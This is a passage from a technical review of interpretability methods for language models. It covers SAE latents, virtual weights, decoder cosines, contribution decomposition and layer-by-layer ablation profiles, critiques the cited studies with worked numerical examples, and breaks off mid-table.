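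The study covered three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One group of latents came from a task about which country a city is in. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these latents had enough usable contexts. Only 25 of them had effects in a single direction, and 14 had effects at opposite ends of an axis. About 19% had some other low-dimensional pattern, 24% had diffuse effects, and most of the remaining 56% fitted no category.

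The other group fired consistently on tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence. Only 3 of these 239 latents had effects in a single direction, but the model relied heavily on the group. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to sets of words and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The lack of a single direction makes sense if the latents help the model to copy. Copying promotes "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, so no fixed set of tokens describes what the latent does.

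These results help explain why steering varies by prompt, but the figure of 25 in 10,632 may make the effects seem more erratic than they are. If every effect had a cosine of 0.7 with some common direction and the remainders were unrelated, the average cosine between pairs would be about 0.49, well below 0.8, even though the latent always pushed the output partly in the same direction. The cosines also give the logits of thousands of very unlikely tokens the same weight as those of likely ones.

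Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that steering will work on a particular token, either. Suppose a latent's effects on two tokens' logits are (−1, 3) in one context and (1, 3) in another. The cosine between these effects is 0.8, but the first token's logit falls in one context and rises in the other, so steering for that token would have the opposite of the intended effect in one of them. This may be a more common cause of reversed steering than a reversal of the whole effect, which Hoang and colleagues found in only 14 latents. However, their experiments removed latents at natural strengths, and pushing a latent far beyond its usual range may produce different patterns.

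### Training SAEs on the model's output

If what a latent responds to is such an unreliable guide to what it does, researchers could train the dictionary on effects from the start. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this for GPT-2 small. Instead of minimising the reconstruction error, their end-to-end SAE feeds the reconstruction through the rest of the frozen model and minimises

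KL divergence between the new and original outputs + sparsity penalty

An SAE trained this way could reproduce the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use, much as a patch can open a dormant path. A second version therefore also penalises errors in the activations of all later layers. The team compared three SAEs at layer 6 that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Trained to match | Latents active per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
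|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. The comparison favours them because the loss in the last column is close to what they were trained to preserve. But giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training text didn't noticeably narrow the gap. The end-to-end version that also matches later activations had automated interpretability scores at least as good as the ordinary SAE's.

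Training SAEs only to match the model's output constrained them too little. Two SAEs trained this way from different random starts learned quite different latents, and the activations they produced in later layers were much further from the original ones. Adding the penalty on later layers made the latents similar across random starts again. End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a lighter variant that starts from a trained SAE and adds the KL term while adjusting only the decoder, which changes what each latent writes but not when it fires.

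A low KL divergence shows that a dictionary as a whole preserves the model's output, but not that its individual latents are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with frozen random parts did nearly as well on this measure as fully trained ones. Braun and colleagues made latents more likely to affect the output, but testing whether a particular latent does still requires an intervention.

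### Learning from contributions

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, change the SAE's input instead of its goal. Their method, CODEC, first calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the output. The simplest version is

contribution = activation × slope of the output with respect to that activation

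In the French example, latent C has a value of 4 on French recipes but the output doesn't depend on it, so the slope and the contribution are both 0. If the later neuron's reading weights are (1, 1) instead, the slope for "flour" is 1 and the contribution is 4, which equals the drop in the logit when we ablated C. In networks with curved functions, the slope changes between a blank input and the real one, so Melander and colleagues mostly used integrated gradients, which average the slope over ten steps between the two.

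CODEC then trains an SAE to rebuild these contributions. Each SAE unit, called a mode, represents a group of the model's hidden units that tend to drive the output together. The main tests used ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the score of the top predicted class as the output. For each of 1,000 classes, the team found the mode that best tracked the class and removed the channels with the most weight in it. Using contribution modes instead of activation modes to choose the channels meant that fewer had to be removed to destroy the model's ability to recognise the class, and that other classes were damaged less. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy.

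The results for ViT-B, an image transformer, are the most direct evidence on whether the units that detect a class also produce the output. In its residual stream, activation modes tracked the classes more closely than contribution modes did. But in the deeper half of the model, removing the activation mode that best tracked a class hurt other classes more than the class itself. Removing contribution modes hurt the intended class more, especially in late layers. The tests were small, with six trials of ten classes per layer, and the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, but they show that the units that best indicate a class can be the wrong ones to remove when targeting that class.

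We should expect CODEC to have some advantage, because its contributions already include the slope of the output that the ablation then changes. Contributions also depend on which output is chosen. A unit that matters only for the second most likely class may contribute nothing to the top one, in which case the dictionary would leave it out.

Computing the contributions takes most of the time. For 50,000 images and 16 layers of ResNet-50, it took 4.1 hours with integrated gradients and 1.3 hours with a faster method that uses a single slope. Training the SAE afterwards took only minutes per layer. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, integrated gradients took about 8 seconds for a text of 128 tokens, and the faster method took about 0.7 seconds. Melander and colleagues project about 11 seconds and 1 second for 4,096 tokens. At those rates, 100 million tokens would take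 about three days with integrated gradients or seven hours with the faster method.

That estimate covers one output quantity per text. An image classifier makes one prediction per image, but a language model makes one at every token, and separating the contributions to each prediction would require many more backward passes. On Gemma-3n, Melander and colleagues measured only the running time and didn't train a dictionary, so we don't yet know whether contribution modes would beat ordinary latents in a language model.

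## Do similar weights show that one feature drives another?

Ablations and contribution scores describe a model's behavior on the texts researchers choose. Weights are the same for every text, so if they showed which features drive which later ones, researchers could map a model's computation without choosing any inputs. Researchers mostly use two measures to compare latents by their weights. The virtual weight compares what an earlier latent writes with what a later latent reads, while the decoder cosine compares what the two latents write.

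### Virtual weights

When an earlier latent s has the value a_s, it adds a_s·d_s to the residual stream. If nothing changes that vector on the way, it adds

a_s · (d_s·e_t)

to the encoder score of a later latent t. The product d_s·e_t is the virtual weight from s to t. It never changes, while a_s depends on the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) splits connections into these two factors for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. A cross-layer transcoder has latents that write to several later layers, so one adds up the decoder directions between s and t before multiplying. Liu and Deng's query and key projections apply the same idea to attention in the next layer.

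Superposition makes most virtual weights non-zero, even between features that have nothing to do with each other. Take the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, with five features in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart. Suppose the model only needs to pass each feature on to its counterpart in a later layer, with encoder and decoder directions that both match the feature. Five of the 25 virtual weights then have a job, but none of the 25 is zero:

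| From feature 1 to | Virtual weight | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | Passes the feature on |
| Features 2 and 5 | 0.31 | None |
| Features 3 and 4 | −0.81 | None |

If feature 1 occurs alone at strength 1, a bias of −0.31 and a ReLU remove all the unwanted signals and leave feature 1 at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 occur together, each gets a score of 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, so the ReLU sets both to 0. Feature 2 is absent but gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so it appears in the output. The model can tolerate such errors if features 1 and 3 rarely occur together. But someone who looks only at the weights will see a strong connection from feature 1 to feature 3 and may conclude that the model learned to suppress one with the other.

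### Interference weights in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives two definitions of a weight that matters. The first compares the virtual weights with ideal weights, roughly those the model would have if it had room to set each connection separately, and counts the difference as interference. The second removes a single virtual weight and measures the change in the loss. If the loss rises, the weight was useful.

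A toy model that passed 100 features through 20 dimensions was trained twice, from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The useful weights were also larger in this model. But in a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them.

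Removing every weight in turn takes too much computation for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Olah and colleagues tried scores that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. The scores looked much more promising when the team judged them by how much of the useful weights' total effect on the loss they captured, rather than by how many useful weights they found. The team describes all of this work as preliminary.

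One of their side experiments helps explain why the largest weights can be the least meaningful. They trained a model on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Training has little reason to separate two features that never meet. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) expresses this for two SAE latents with values z_i and z_j:

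interference = (d_i·d_j) · average of z_i·z_j

If the latents never fire together, the average is zero and their directions can overlap at no cost.

### Effective and helpful weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code, with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents plus an error term, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, latents and output logits. This gave 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

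They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the output distribution, measured as a KL divergence. For a weight w from a source with value s to the logit of token j, which has probability p_j, it is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s²·p_j·(1 − p_j)

If s is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is over 200 times as effective because its token was already much more probable. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it, as in the toy model, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness.

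For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though it rarely has much effect because its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second.

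Large weights can be informative or misleading. One latent fires on Chinese text, and its largest weights connect it to the byte tokens that begin Chinese characters, which helps explain what it detects. Another latent fires on newlines in blocks of code, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Those weights matter little because position also reaches the latent through attention, and the two inputs almost cancel. The latent depends on attention to earlier code, and negative weights from whitespace tokens stop it from firing in the wrong places.

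Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Share of virtual weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, so most of the weights are close to useless. But the smallest version in the table has 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. The model did much worse with 1% of the weights, which is about as many as the original has parameters.

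Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference won't by itself make the model sparse enough to understand, and they doubt that a better score for individual weights would help much. They suspect that tokens and transcoder latents are the wrong basis for describing the model. A description that grouped tokens by language or part of speech, for instance, might need far fewer connections.

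Their main evidence is a random sample of 7,765 weights, of which 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. That figure probably overstates how many weights matter, because about 40% were negative, most effects were tiny, and a weight with almost no effect can easily come out positive. Still, tens of percent remained when the team counted only weights whose confidence intervals excluded zero. Only about 2.4% of all weights accounted for 90% of the positive helpfulness, which would be 8 million weights, nearly three times the original parameter count. This estimate comes from removing weights one at a time, so it may not hold if all the other weights are removed together.

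### Adding co-activation

A cheaper way to reduce interference is to favour connections between latents that fire together. One such score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA = (average of a_s·a_t / average of a_t) · virtual weight

If s and t never fire on the same token, TWERA is zero however large the virtual weight is. This removes many interference weights, but it also removes real inhibitory connections, because if s always switches t off, the two never fire together.

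Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested a simpler version on three image models. They multiplied each virtual weight by the share of inputs on which both latents fire. For each of 50 image classes, they replaced the ten highest-ranked upstream latents with their average values and measured classification accuracy:

| Latents ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
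|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Highest virtual weights | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Highest co-activation | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Highest product of the two | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Ranking latents by the product found more important ones than ranking by either factor alone, by a large margin in CLIP and the supervised model. The result for DINO is less convincing because ablating the latents found with the product lowered accuracy by only 0.05 more than ablating those found with the virtual weights. Ablating random latents in CLIP changed accuracy by 0.06. The experiment also removed whole latents, so it shows that the ranking finds latents that matter but doesn't test the individual connections.

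Co-activation can also help distinguish latents that look alike. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents that fire on "green" and mostly promote tokens related to green. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", and inhibiting the other did nothing. Ranking their downstream connections by TWERA showed that the first latent fed latents for naming colours, while the second fed latents for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

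To see whether this generalises, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent had a steering effect on a given prompt. A language model ranked the candidates, scoring 0 if it put the right one first and 1 if it put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activate each latent, 0.381 when it also saw the downstream latents, and 0.355 when the tokens that each latent promotes were added. The downstream latents helped, but ten groups is a small sample and the model still often failed to put the right latent first.

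### Matching decoder directions across layers

The decoder cosine is simpler to compute than any of these scores, and researchers use it to trace features across layers. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare a residual-stream latent's decoder direction with those of latents in the previous residual stream and in the layer's MLP and attention outputs, looking for the closest match in each. If the best match is in the previous residual stream, the feature probably already existed. If only the MLP or attention output has a close match, that component may have created the feature.

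In Gemma 2 2B, cosine similarity predicted well which of the matched latents fired together with the target. Removing the closest match also switched the target off more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, although the two rates were about the same for MLP and attention latents.

That comparison included only latents near the top of the cosine ranking, so it can show that close matches often affect the target, but not how many latents with low cosines also do. Close matches between residual streams may not show that one feature drives another. The stream carries most features forward unchanged, so the earlier and later latents may be two measurements of the same feature.

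### Triples of latents

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, searched for effects first and looked at the cosines afterwards. They studied triples made up of a residual latent s before a layer, a latent u in the layer's MLP output, and a target latent t in the residual stream after the layer. For each triple, they calculated how much more active t is when s and u fire together than one would expect from their separate effects:

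interaction score = (E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

Here E[t | s] is the average value of t on tokens where s fires. Suppose t averages 0.5 overall, 1 when s fires, 1.5 when u fires and 5 when both fire, with a standard deviation of 1. The score is 5 − 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. If t averaged 2 when both fired, the score would be 0, because the two effects would add up.

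The score only shows which latents fire together, so the team also ran an ablation. On tokens where both s and u fire, they subtracted u's contribution from the MLP output and re-encoded the resulting stream. They called an effect strong if t's average rose or fell by at least two of its standard deviations.

In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, filtering 199 million candidates from 20 million tokens left 262,735 triples, of which 38,125 had strong effects. In 88.0% of the strong triples, neither s nor u had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with t. In 62.1%, neither reached even 0.4.

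But when u did have a high cosine with t, the effect was usually strong. Two measures capture this difference. Precision is now the share of selected triples that have strong effects, and recall is the share of all strong triples that the selection includes:

| Triples selected | Number | Strong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |
| Cosine of u with t at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
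| Cosine of u with t at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |

An MLP latent chosen by a cosine threshold of 0.7 is the right pick about 70% of the time, nearly five times the base rate. But the threshold misses about 94% of the strong triples, so it is a poor way to list everything that drives the target. The true recall could be even lower, because the filtering removed candidates that were rare or weak on every token.

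The cosine was a better guide to strong effects in Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores at layer 22, and 12,139 had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of these, and both were below 0.4 in 18.9%. Of the full set of 231,198 triples, the 30,000 with the highest cosine between u and t included 68.2% of the strong ones, while a random 30,000 would include about 13%. The 30,000 with the highest cosine between s and t included 13.8%, so that cosine was almost no help.

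### Why low cosines can go with strong effects

Two latents can activate a third together even if neither is closely aligned with it. Suppose t's encoder and decoder both have the direction (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) and t has a bias of −4, while s writes along (1, 0, 0) and u along (0, 1, 0). Both s and u have a cosine of 0.6 with t, below the 0.7 threshold. If s and u each have the value 5, each adds 3 to t's score. That is too little to activate t alone, but together they give it a value of 6 − 4 = 2. Ablating u returns t to 0.

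The cosine also doesn't measure how active a latent is, so a latent that fires strongly can have a large effect despite a low cosine. This happened with the latent that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short".

Another reason is that the decoder cosine compares u with what t writes, when what matters for t's activation is what t reads. Droste and colleagues encoded the stream straight after the MLP, so no later layer could alter the effect. Removing u therefore changed t's encoder score by exactly

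−a_u · (d_u·e_t)

which is u's value times its virtual weight to t. The only remaining step was the TopK rule. The team didn't test how well virtual weights would have found the strong triples. Their results are thus good evidence that decoder cosines miss most strong effects, but they don't show that the weights as a whole lack the information.

Some of the strong triples with low cosines may involve only modest changes in the target, because a strong effect is defined relative to the target's standard deviation. A sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so its standard deviation can be much smaller than its value when it fires. The Pythia SAEs keep 100 of 33,024 latents active, so an average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens. If it always fires at the same strength, its standard deviation is about 5.5% of that strength, and losing 11% of its activation counts as a strong effect.

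It is also less certain that s and u act jointly. The team ablated u only where s was active, and the drop in t might have been just as large without s. In a smaller experiment on the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, they ablated s and measured u, and found a strong effect in 91.9% of the pairs. This suggests that s often drives u, which then drives t, so a connection through the MLP may explain some cases better than two inputs that combine at t.

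### Checking connections with activations

If high weights are worth investigating but not reliable enough to trust, one can use them to propose connections and then run the model to check them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, do this with WeightLens, which describes transcoder latents by the tokens that activate them. It works through the layers in order:

1. Multiply the latent's encoder direction by the token embeddings and keep tokens with unusually high scores, at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, depending on the model.
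2. Compute the virtual weights from all latents in earlier layers, keep those at least 3 standard deviations above the mean, and add the tokens in their descriptions to the candidates.
3. Run each candidate token through the model by itself and keep only the tokens that activate the latent.

The last step is essential because, if virtual weights were normally distributed noise, about 22 of the 16,384 latents in each earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B would still pass the threshold of 3.

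A latent in layer 20 of that model, which fires on "all", shows how the steps work together. Its direct weights are misleading, because none of the tokens with the highest direct scores ("Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente") activates it. But it also has a very strong virtual weight from a latent in layer 18, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL". This connection was real, since the layer 18 latent was one of the two largest contributors to the layer 20 latent on the prompt "The team completed all".

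WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had the lowest share because most of its latents respond to specific contexts rather than particular tokens.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with others that a language model wrote from strongly activating texts. Clarity measures whether new texts written to fit a description activate the latent more than ordinary text does. Purity measures whether the latent fires mainly on text that fits the description. Both are best at 1:

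| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Clarity: WeightLens | Clarity: activating texts | Purity: WeightLens | Purity: activating texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

WeightLens has better clarity in all of these layers but worse purity. The tokens it confirms activate the latent, but they often cover only part of what it responds to. One latent in layer 3 fires on Python code that draws plots. A latent for "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but neither word activates it without surrounding code, so WeightLens rejects them. It keeps "receptor", which activates the latent but is unrelated to plotting.

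The check also tests only whether a token activates the later latent. A token inherited from an earlier latent passes if it activates the later one by any route, even if the virtual weight between them has no effect. Confirming the connection itself would require ablating the earlier latent and seeing whether the later one's activation falls.

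## What does a profile across layers show?

WeightLens confirmed tokens for a smaller share of latents in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama than in earlier or later layers. Researchers often repeat one measurement at every layer like this, and the resulting curve is called a depth profile. The curve's shape may reflect what the model does at each stage, but it can also come from the rule for selecting latents, differences between the layers' SAEs, or the number of layers after the measured one.

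### Token alignment by depth

Liu and Deng applied their three tests for a tight cluster of top tokens to every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both Gemma models, the share of latents that pass the tests on the decoder–unembedding projection is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. The share for the encoder–embedding projection follows a similar U-shape. In Llama, by contrast, the encoder share starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model, while the decoder share starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

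Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma's shared embedding matrix and Llama's separate ones. Suppose an early latent recognises the token " cat" and a late latent predicts it. The early one reads and writes along the token's embedding, and the late one reads and writes along its unembedding column:

| Latent | Shared matrix: encoder test | Shared matrix: decoder test | Separate matrices: encoder test | Separate matrices: decoder test |
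|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, recognises " cat" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Late, predicts " cat" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

With a shared matrix, both tests count both kinds of latent, so both profiles are high at both ends. An early Gemma latent that passes the decoder test may therefore play no role in predicting its token. The argument also requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to be similar. They are similar in the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, with an average cosine of about 0.8, though only 0.55 in early layers.

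This explanation fits the curves well, but comparing three models isn't enough to isolate it, because Llama's SAEs also come from a different team and have twice as many latents, a different selection rule and less similar encoder and decoder directions. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a shared matrix and one without. The choice of cut-offs is a smaller concern, since moving them anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles left the ranking of layers almost unchanged for the decoder (rank correlations of at least 0.95) and changed it somewhat more for the encoder (at least 0.72).

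Weight-based profiles can follow a model's architecture closely. In Gemma, Liu and Deng's simulated attention scores are negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle, roughly the reverse of the U. The number of latents with specialised attention roles also rises and falls every two layers in Gemma, but not in Llama. This oscillation matches Gemma-2's alternation between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text.

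These curves all count latents whose weights meet a criterion, and don't measure whether the model uses them. The size of the latents' effects varies across layers in a different way. In Liu and Deng's ablations in Gemma-2-9B, the median change in the token's logit was about five times as large at layer 40 as at layer 5, so latents in the two arms of the U have effects of very different sizes.

The profile also depends on the readout. When latents were ablated in Llama, the median logit change rose from 1.2 at layer 16 to 4.6 at layer 30, but the median KL divergence peaked at 0.31 at layer 22 and had fallen to 0.12 by layer 30. The latents at layer 30 therefore appear to matter more than those at layer 22 when measured by logit change, but less when measured by KL divergence.

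### Two ways to find single-token latents

Cho and colleagues conducted the largest study of ablation effects across depth, analysing 3.9 million latents from GPT-2 small, three Gemma models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used two detectors to look for single-token latents, which respond to one word and its variants.

The activation detector takes the 20 tokens that most activate a latent. The second-highest activation must be at most 70% of the highest, at least 60% of the 20 tokens must be variants of one word, and the word must be complete. In GPT-2 small, 364 latents pass, including ones for "triangle" and "Manhattan", and 331 of them are in layer 0. This concentration is less surprising given that the GPT-2 SAEs read the stream as it enters each block, so at layer 0 it contains only the token's embedding and its position. In *Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues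 (2024), the layer 0 SAE reads the stream after the first block, so "layer 0" refers to different places in the two models.

For Llama, Cho and colleagues used SAEs from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). The activation detector finds almost nothing in these SAEs. Cho and colleagues report that single-token latents are 46 times as common in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama, but their percentages imply only about 23 such latents in Gemma and one in Llama.

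They blame the way the Llama SAEs were converted after training. He and colleagues trained them with TopK, which makes a set number of latents fire on every token, and then switched to a fixed threshold, which keeps that number only on average. This explanation seems incomplete, because both rules leave strong activations unchanged and the detector uses only the strongest. The detector also rejects latents that respond about equally to variants of a word. For example, a latent that activates at 10 on "Park" and 9 on "park" fails because the gap is only 10%.

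The decoder detector applies a percentile rule to the gap between a latent's two highest token cosines. It selected 2,872 Llama latents, all of which fired on their token. Ablating the latent lowered the token's logit in 88.3% of cases and changed it by more than 0.1 in 69.7%. Llama's SAEs therefore do contain token latents, which the first detector missed.

However, the percentile rule limits the second detector to 1% of latents, which is 164 in a Gemma SAE with 16,384 and 328 in a Llama SAE with 32,768. Layer 1 of Llama has exactly 328. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found that most of the eight SAE designs they compared had between 0.92 and 0.99% single-token latents. They conclude that the activation function makes little difference, but the 1% limit would produce much of that agreement by itself.

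The ceiling also undermines their contrast between GPT-2, which has 91% of its single-token latents in one layer, and Gemma-2-2B, where no layer has more than about 6%. The GPT-2 figure comes from the activation detector and the Gemma figure from the decoder detector. With the decoder detector, no layer of Gemma-2-2B could have more than 164 of the 2,626 latents found, or 6.2%.

The choice of matrix affects the profile even more. Cho and colleagues compared decoder directions with the input embeddings, and in Llama the number of latents this selects falls from 328 at layer 1 to one at layer 31. Liu and Deng compared decoders from the same collection of SAEs with the unembedding, and found that the aligned share rises to over half. Both results can hold because a late latent that promotes a token writes along that token's unembedding column, which Cho and colleagues didn't check. In Gemma-2-2B,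 where the input embedding and unembedding are the same matrix, Cho and colleagues' counts form a rough U, with 157 latents at layer 2, 51 at layer 19 and 101 at layer 25.

Noël reimplemented the single-token detector for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found only 41% to 44% of the reported prevalence, using about four times as much text. Noël couldn't explain the discrepancy, and treats it as a question about the detector, not the ablation results.

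### What happened when the latents were removed

Cho and colleagues ran their ablations on the latents from the decoder detector. They subtracted each latent's contribution at every position where it fired, recorded the change in its token's logit and averaged over positions. They excluded latents that fired at fewer than five positions. In each layer, a one-sided rank test then asked whether the logits fell more for these latents than for the controls. The 178 significant layers out of 208 were spread unevenly across models:

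| Model and SAEs | Significant layers | Median change in logit | "Recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
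| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.

The direction of the effect is very consistent, but the effect is usually tiny. In six of the seven rows, the median latent changed its token's odds by less than 3%. A minority of latents had much larger effects. Across all models, ablation changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of number latents and 38% of function-word latents, but only 13% of content-noun latents.

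The controls are weaker than they appear. Cho and colleagues matched them to the single-token latents on average activation when active, and measured both at the same positions, but they don't say that a control had to be active there. A random latent is inactive on most tokens, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. In Gemma-2-9B, the median change for the controls was 0.00000. If most controls were inactive, the test mainly showed that ablating an active latent has a larger effect than ablating an inactive one. Liu and Deng avoided this problem by requiring each control to be active at the same position.

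The readout is unusual as well. A single-token latent mostly fires on its own token, so the measured logit is often the score for repeating that token immediately, which is rare in text. Lowering the score of an unlikely token barely changes the model's output, so it matters that Cho and colleagues call the latents causally necessary only "at the measured readouts".

### Why the effect on the logit rises with depth

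In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the logit grew with depth. For the BatchTopK SAEs, it rose from 0.006 in the first quarter of layers to 0.182 in the last quarter, with a rank correlation of 0.97. For Gemma Scope, it rose from 0.020 to 0.262, with a correlation of 0.70. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation was 0.81, but the rise was uneven: the drop was 0.23 at layer 1, 0.006 at layer 8, 0.62 at layer 39 and 0.22 at the last layer. In Llama, the drop shrank with depth, from 1.83 at layer 1 to mostly between 0.4 and 1.0 in the middle layers and 0.11 at layer 30.

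Cho and colleagues interpret the Gemma pattern as a division of labour in which late latents shape the output directly. But part of the rise may come from the stream getting longer with depth. The formula for a latent's direct effect, −a·(d·u)/s, has no term for depth, but the activation a tends to grow with depth because the SAE has to reconstruct a longer vector. Suppose the stream has length 20 at one layer and 200 at a later one, and a latent supplies a tenth of that length at each. If its decoder directions have length 1, its activation is 2 at the first layer and 20 at the second. If d·u is 0.6 and s is 4 at both layers, ablation lowers the logit by 0.3 at the first and by 3 at the second. The effect is ten times as large at the later layer, even though the latent's alignment and its share of the stream's length are unchanged. Dividing each effect by the length of the vector removed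 gives 0.15 logits per unit at both layers.

The stream grows because it is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. If n outputs are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is √n times as long as each one. That alone would make the stream about 3.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 2. Real growth can be much larger. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled activations before training because the raw lengths can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer.

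Later layers may also remove what an early latent writes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into a model's stream and tracked the difference it made. The part of the difference along the injected direction shrank exponentially over the following layers. An early latent's contribution could therefore vanish before the output even if several components had already used it. Its effect on the logit would then understate its importance, while a late latent's contribution would reach the output almost intact.

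Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so a latent that the detector selects for its alignment with a token's input embedding need not promote that token directly. The rise with depth disappears in Llama, which suggests that the rise in Gemma depends at least partly on its shared matrix. The large drop at layer 1 of Llama is therefore more interesting than the late effects in Gemma, since much of that drop probably passes through later layers that read the latent.

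### Disruption in later layers

Cho and colleagues also measured how much each ablation changed the logit lens's readout of the token at later layers. They found that ablations in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as those in late layers, and conclude that early latents are anchors that later layers depend on.

But an early layer has many more layers after it. In a model with 26 layers, the first quarter has an average of about 22 later layers, while the last quarter has about 3 or fewer. If the totals add up disruption over later layers, as their name suggests, an ablation that did equal damage to every later layer would produce a total 7 to 9 times as large in the first quarter. Dividing the reported totals by the approximate number of later layers gives a different picture:

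| Model and SAEs | Total, first quarter | Total, last quarter | Ratio of totals | Approximate ratio per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
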